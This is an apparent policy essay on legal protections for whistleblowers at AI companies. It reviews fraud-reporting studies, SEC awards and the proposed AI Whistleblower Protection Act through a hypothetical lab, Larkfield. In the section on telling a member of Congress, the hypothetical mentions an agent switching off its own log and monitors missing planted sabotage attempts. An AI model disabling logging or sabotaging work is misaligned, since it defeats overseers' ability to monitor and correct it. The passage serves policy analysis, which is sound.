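In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They found the cases through shareholder lawsuits, excluded suits that looked frivolous, and identified who first exposed each fraud. Employees exposed 17% of them. Auditors exposed 10% and the SEC 7%, although both are supposed to look for problems in companies' accounts.

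In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, resigning under pressure or ending up with very different duties as a result of blowing the whistle.

Rewards seem to make people more willing to take the risk. Under the False Claims Act, someone who knows that a company has defrauded the federal government can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. These suits are common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues saw no sign that the rewards also led to more frivolous suits. Health care differs from other industries in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap, but they probably explain much of it.

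The study could include only frauds that came out, so it can't show how many employees knew about a fraud and kept quiet.

### Does reporting change what companies do?

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed more than a million reports that employees of listed American companies made through a large hotline provider. They estimated that one standard deviation more reports (roughly the gap between an average company and one just inside the top sixth by number of reports) was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in settlements over three years.

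The reports may not have caused the difference, since a well-run company might encourage staff to speak up and also avoid lawsuits for other reasons. But the result is a good reason not to treat a busy hotline as a sign of trouble. If a frontier developer with thousands of employees told its board that nobody had raised a safety concern all year, the directors should probably be worried.

External complaints may also deter misconduct. In *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (2017), Jaron Wilde compared similar companies with and without employee whistleblower complaints. After the complaints, accounting irregularities became less likely at the companies whose employees had complained, and the effect lasted at least two years.

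These studies apply best to AI problems that resemble fraud, such as a manager faking a safety test or a company lying about an incident. In those cases, someone has broken a rule, there are records to check, and senior people may not know. But Larkfield's executives already know about the December plan because they made it. An internal report could still change their minds, for example by showing that the agents are less reliable than they thought, but the hotline studies don't measure how often that happens.

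### Who wins retaliation cases?

Richard Moberly examined more than 700 decisions from the first three years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's whistleblower provisions for *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007). Employees won 3.6% of the cases that Department of Labor investigators decided and 6.5% of those that went to a hearing. Counting settlements would raise these figures, and some of the claims were surely weak. But Moberly found that officials often dismissed cases on narrow legal grounds without asking whether the employer had retaliated.

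In 2010, two senators who had helped write those provisions complained that the department had dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) write in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that many of these employees lost because they worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress changed the law to cover subsidiaries in 2010, eight years after passing it. Both sets of figures are old, and the law now treats employees better, but they are a warning to anyone drafting a new statute that a few poorly chosen words can leave people unprotected for years.

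### Rewards that depend on a fine

The SEC also pays eligible whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money collected when their original information leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

In the year to September 2025, the SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people, an average of about $1.25 million. It had awarded $255 million the year before. The law firm Outten & Golden (2026) also notes that the agency lost 17% of its staff during the year. In the following three months, the SEC rejected all 24 claims it decided, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. By August 2026, total payouts were slightly higher than the year before, but *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026)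 reports that the average award was the smallest ever.

A whistleblower is unlikely to receive an SEC award, so an employee with a family to support can't count on one. The SEC received a record 27,000 or so tips in fiscal 2025, 12,000 of them from two people (Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for February 2026*). Everyone else sent about 15,000, and 48 people received awards that year. These figures don't give a success rate, because most of the winners had sent their tips in earlier years.

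This kind of reward is a poor fit for a lawful plan. If Larkfield has broken no law, it pays no fine, so the whistleblower gets no award. Some violations would also bring little or no reward. California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, so a case about one violation would fall just short of the SEC's threshold. Without a threshold, the largest possible award would be 30% of that penalty, or $300,000, which is less than many AI engineers earn in a year.

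Rewards make more sense where fines are large and the offence is clear. In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay people who report illegal exports of advanced chips. The bill goes next to the House of Representatives, according to the Office of Mike Rounds' *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*. The reward would be 10% to 30% of the fines collected, according to New Kerala's *US Senate Passes Chips Smuggling Bill to Curb China Exports* (2026). It could go to a shipping clerk who finds a false export form, but not to someone who merely thinks that chips in an American data centre are being used for dangerous experiments.

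### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act and its rivals

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) would ban employers from punishing people for certain reports about AI, but it offers no rewards for reporting. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. A companion bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, H.R. 3460, contains the same ban.

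In June 2025, 22 groups wrote in support of the bill to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by Chuck Grassley's office. By January 2026, the National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for the bill, described it as stalled in committee. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. Tech Policy Press called the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote.

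Neither standalone bill appears to have left committee by early December 2026. Smulison, in *The Future of AI Regulation*, also describes both as pending. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced in the next Congress.

Other proposals overlap with this one. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that two House members released in June 2026, includes whistleblower protections for employees of frontier developers. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the act would also restrict state laws for three years. This could leave employees worse off if the restriction applied to state whistleblower laws with stronger protections. In October, three House members introduced a bill to protect people who report wrongdoing at workplaces under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, which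 would include most AI companies (Office of Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026)).

### Who could report, about what and to whom?

In their report for California, Bommasani and colleagues set out the main choices for legislators: whether to protect only employees or also contractors and other outsiders, whether to cover dangers that break no law, and where people should take their reports. They suggested that legislators could borrow from cybersecurity, where some rules protect people who report flaws in good faith.

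S. 1792 would protect any employer's paid employees and independent contractors, both current and former, whereas SB 53 protects only certain safety staff. All forty Larkfield engineers who know about the plan would therefore qualify under S. 1792.

The bill doesn't cover most outside evaluators. METR's researchers, for example, work for METR, which took no payment from Anthropic for its 2026 assessment. If one of them warned Congress about an unreleased model and Anthropic cut off their access in response, the researcher would have no claim against Anthropic. Gitau and colleagues, who work with AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, support the bill but want to close this gap. They would protect anyone a company has given access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement. That wording may be too broad, since it could include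 thousands of customers who try an early version of a product, but Congress could limit it to safety testing.

An employee could report any of three subjects:

- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire technology at or near the state of the art
- a violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI
- a "failure to appropriately respond" when AI may create a "substantial and specific danger" to national security or to people's health or safety

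The second subject leaves out state law, although the states have passed most of the American rules for frontier developers. If Larkfield broke its own safety framework, it would violate SB 53 but probably no federal law. An engineer who reported the breach to a member of Congress would have to show that it also involved a substantial danger. Gitau and colleagues would add violations of state AI laws. They concede that this would complicate the courts' work, but that seems worth accepting while Congress has so few rules of its own.

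The employee could take the report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. The employee would not have to warn the company first. A report to an independent director might not be protected, because the bill protects reports to someone "working for the employer", and a court might decide that an outside director doesn't.

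### Proof, deadlines and compensation

An employee who suffered retaliation would first file a complaint with the Department of Labor. The standard of proof would be much the same as SB 53's. Once the employee showed that the report contributed to the punishment, the company would need clear and convincing evidence to avoid liability. The bill takes these rules from a statute that protects airline workers, and Gitau and colleagues consider them best practice.

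If the department made no final decision within 180 days, the employee could go to federal court and request a jury trial. But the bill applies the contributing-factor rules only to complaints at the department, and its section on court cases doesn't mention them. A company would probably argue that the employee had to meet a tougher test in court by proving that they would have kept their job if they had said nothing. Sarbanes-Oxley avoids this problem by applying the same rules in both places, and adding one sentence to the bill would do the same.

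The bill's deadline for suing is unclear, which is a risk for employees. It bars court cases brought more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after the employee knew the relevant facts. Suppose the bill were law and Larkfield dismissed an engineer on 1 October 2026, telling her why. She could sue until October 2029 if the earlier limit applies, or until October 2032 if the later one does. Gitau and colleagues assume the later one applies, and they are probably right, because the bill also sets an absolute limit of ten years, which would be pointless if nobody could sue after six.

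But she would first have to complain to the Department of Labor, and the bill adopts the airline statute's procedures for that, which give an employee 90 days. She would apparently have until 30 December 2026, and if she missed that date, the six years would not help her. During those 90 days she would also be looking for a lawyer and perhaps a new job.

An employee who won would get their job back, double their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Double pay could be less generous than it sounds at an AI company, because so much pay comes as shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures in which an Anthropic engineer's median pay is about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it equity. Double pay for one year would be $480,000 to $624,000 if a court ignored the equity, and $1.1 million if it counted the equity. Courts disagree about how to treat shares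 an employee hasn't fully earned yet, so Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity explicitly, a recommendation that Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI supports.

Whistleblowers who lose their jobs can also lose their immigration status. Someone on an H-1B visa, which depends on an employer's sponsorship, normally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. They would have to wait 180 days before going to court. Gitau and colleagues propose letting such employees stay and work for up to two years, with renewals while the complaint is pending.

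They also want judges to be able to protect an employee's job before the final ruling. The bill may already offer some of this protection, because the airline statute lets the Department of Labor order a company to reinstate an employee while the case continues, but it would be safer to say so explicitly. Another proposal comes from California, which presumes retaliation if a company punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the company can show otherwise.

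### Silence agreements and going public

The bill would prevent contracts from waiving an employee's rights and arbitration agreements from keeping retaliation claims out of court. If Larkfield's non-disclosure agreement forbade staff to talk to Congress, Larkfield couldn't use it to punish an employee for making a protected report.

Larkfield could still write such an agreement, and an engineer who didn't know it was unenforceable might obey it. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 makes the silencing agreement itself a violation, and Tech Policy Press reports that one case in fiscal 2024 led to an $18 million penalty. Gitau and colleagues would add a similar ban to the AI bill, along with fines for retaliation of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue. These changes would help employees before they speak, when the promise of compensation several years later may not reassure them much.

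The bill does not protect someone who goes to the press. Gitau and colleagues would protect press disclosures when earlier reports had failed, when the danger was imminent and serious, or when using official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or evidence being concealed. They would exclude classified information. They acknowledge that protecting direct disclosure to the public would be unprecedented in the United States.

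This is the hardest of their proposals to support as drafted, because it doesn't exclude trade secrets. An engineer might reasonably but wrongly believe that reporting to a regulator would be futile, and then publish a training method that rivals could copy. The proposal would be more convincing if it protected only the disclosure of information that people need to understand the danger.

### Employers' objections

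Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, warned in June 2025 that companies could face complaints about biased algorithms, inadequate safeguards or "other subjective concerns", and that they would need to keep more records and rewrite their policies. The firm also said the bill might cover every employer that uses AI, as well as the companies that build it.

The complaint that the bill is too broad has some merit. Its definition of AI covers a lot of ordinary software, and any federal violation "committed during" the use of AI counts. If a warehouse used an AI scheduling system to underpay its staff, an ordinary wage dispute might become an AI whistleblower case with double back pay. Congress could limit this part of the bill to violations that depend on what the AI does. But limiting the whole bill to frontier developers would be a mistake, because a hospital or power company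 could also use AI dangerously.

Unfounded reports are a real problem, as the two people who sent the SEC 12,000 tips show. But the bill would only prevent a company from punishing the person who made a report. It wouldn't let that person stop the company's research. To be protected, the person would also need to reasonably believe what they reported, which is a stricter test than sincerity. Fisher Phillips states that the bill excludes reports made in bad faith, and Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes its test as good faith, but the bill's protection for reports mentions neither. In practice, the reasonable-belief test would exclude people who know their report is false, as well as people who sincerely fear a danger that no competent engineer would recognise.

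A company's worry about trade secrets is more serious, especially when the recipient is a member of Congress. A regulator usually has a legal duty to protect confidential business information and secure systems for handling it. But a member of Congress could read out Larkfield's plans in a debate, and Larkfield could not sue, because the US Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say there.

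Supporters can reply that companies already share secrets with Congress, that most members have little reason to help a company's competitors, and that an engineer can describe a danger without handing over a model's weights. The bill also protects only a "lawful act", which should stop someone from stealing a whole research archive and calling it a report, but could also cause trouble for an honest employee.

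### Telling a member of Congress about the December plan

Suppose the bill becomes law. In September, a Larkfield engineer tells her senator that the company will let agents launch most training experiments without human approval starting in December. The plan is legal. Larkfield finds out that she told the senator and fires her.

She easily meets some of the conditions. She is a paid employee of Larkfield, and she told a member of Congress. The bill covers the development and use of AI as well as its deployment, so it doesn't matter that Larkfield hasn't released the system. She only has to point to a danger that AI "may pose", not prove that anything will go wrong.

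Her case then depends on the words "substantial and specific". A general fear that unsupervised research could end in disaster probably wouldn't qualify. She would have a much stronger case if she gave facts that a senator's staff could check: an agent had switched off its own log in June, the company's monitors had missed 28 of 200 planted sabotage attempts, and agents would soon be launching 140 unapproved experiments a week.

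Even then, Larkfield could argue that it hadn't failed to respond, since it might have ordered better monitors or made the plan conditional on a tougher test. It could also argue that it couldn't have failed in September to respond to a danger that wouldn't arise until December. She would answer that approving the plan with weak monitors was itself the failure, and that she needs only a reasonable belief that it was. Nobody knows which side a court would favor, because no other federal whistleblower law appears to use the phrase.

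Gitau and colleagues want to delete the requirement that the company's response to a danger be inadequate. They argue that it would force employees to prove both the danger and the inadequate response, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, however superficial. Federal employees have been protected for decades when they report a "substantial and specific danger", without this extra condition. Sparing a company a needless scandal while it fixes a problem is a reasonable aim, but the bill only protects reports to officials or colleagues, not public disclosures. Officials may also want to know about a serious danger even while the company is dealing with it.

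| What the engineer reports | The bill as introduced | Without "failure to appropriately respond" |
|---|---|---|
| Agents will run most experiments without approval | Probably not protected; no specific danger | Probably not protected |
| The same, plus the log and the failed monitor tests; managers ignored them | Probably protected | Protected, with less to argue about |
| The same facts, but managers have promised better monitors | Doubtful | Probably protected |
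| Agents have access to the weights on a poorly secured computer that outsiders could reach | Probably protected as a security lapse | The same |

The last row of the table shows a way around the problem: an employee who reports a security lapse that could let someone acquire advanced AI doesn't have to show any danger to the public or any failure to respond. If the same plan also made Larkfield's models easier to steal, the engineer would be wise to report that too. It is odd that the bill would protect her more reliably for warning about theft than for warning about an uncontrolled research programme, but senators from both parties easily agree about technology theft.

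She could still lose because of the words "lawful act". The immunity in federal trade secret law may not apply to a report about a lawful plan, so Larkfield could claim that she had unlawfully disclosed its secrets. A judge might well reject that argument, because accepting it would make the protection for reporting lawful dangers nearly useless whenever a plan was secret. Congress could settle this by extending the immunity to every report that the bill protects. Neither the bill nor Gitau and colleagues' amendments would do so explicitly.

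She might also have reported a danger she could have prevented by refusing to build the system, but the bill wouldn't protect a refusal. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting employees who refuse orders they reasonably believe are unlawful, but that wouldn't help an engineer who refused to carry out this plan.

### Rewards, stronger remedies or better channels?

The evidence for rewards is the strongest, at least for fraud. It supports paying people who expose violations that carry large fines, such as false statements to investors. Lawful plans produce no fines, so rewarding people who disclose them would require another source of money and someone to decide which warnings deserved it. It would also give employees a reason to make plans sound as frightening as possible.

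Stronger remedies are useful, but their value depends on the chance of winning. Suppose speaking out would cost an engineer $1 million in pay and shares, and the law offers $600,000 with a 10% chance of success. The expected compensation is $60,000. Doubling the award raises that to $120,000, while tripling the chance of success raises it to $180,000, which is still far less than the engineer would lose. These figures are invented, but they illustrate a reason to fix the bill's unclear wording before arguing about the size of awards.

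A channel that lets her raise the alarm without losing her job would be worth more to her than any of them. Aviation has had one since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send confidential reports of hazards to NASA, which removes the names and passes on warnings to the aviation regulator and the industry. NASA can't punish anyone, and reports don't have to accuse anyone of breaking a rule. The system receives around 100,000 reports a year. Researchers can't easily tell how many accidents it has prevented, because aviation has become safer for many other reasons, but it is a much closer model for warning about future dangers than a fraud hotline is.

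A similar office for AI could collect warnings from several companies and ask questions about a practice without revealing which employee mentioned it. It would work less well for a plan known to only forty people at one company. Larkfield could guess where the questions came from, so its engineers would still need a law that stopped the company from punishing them.
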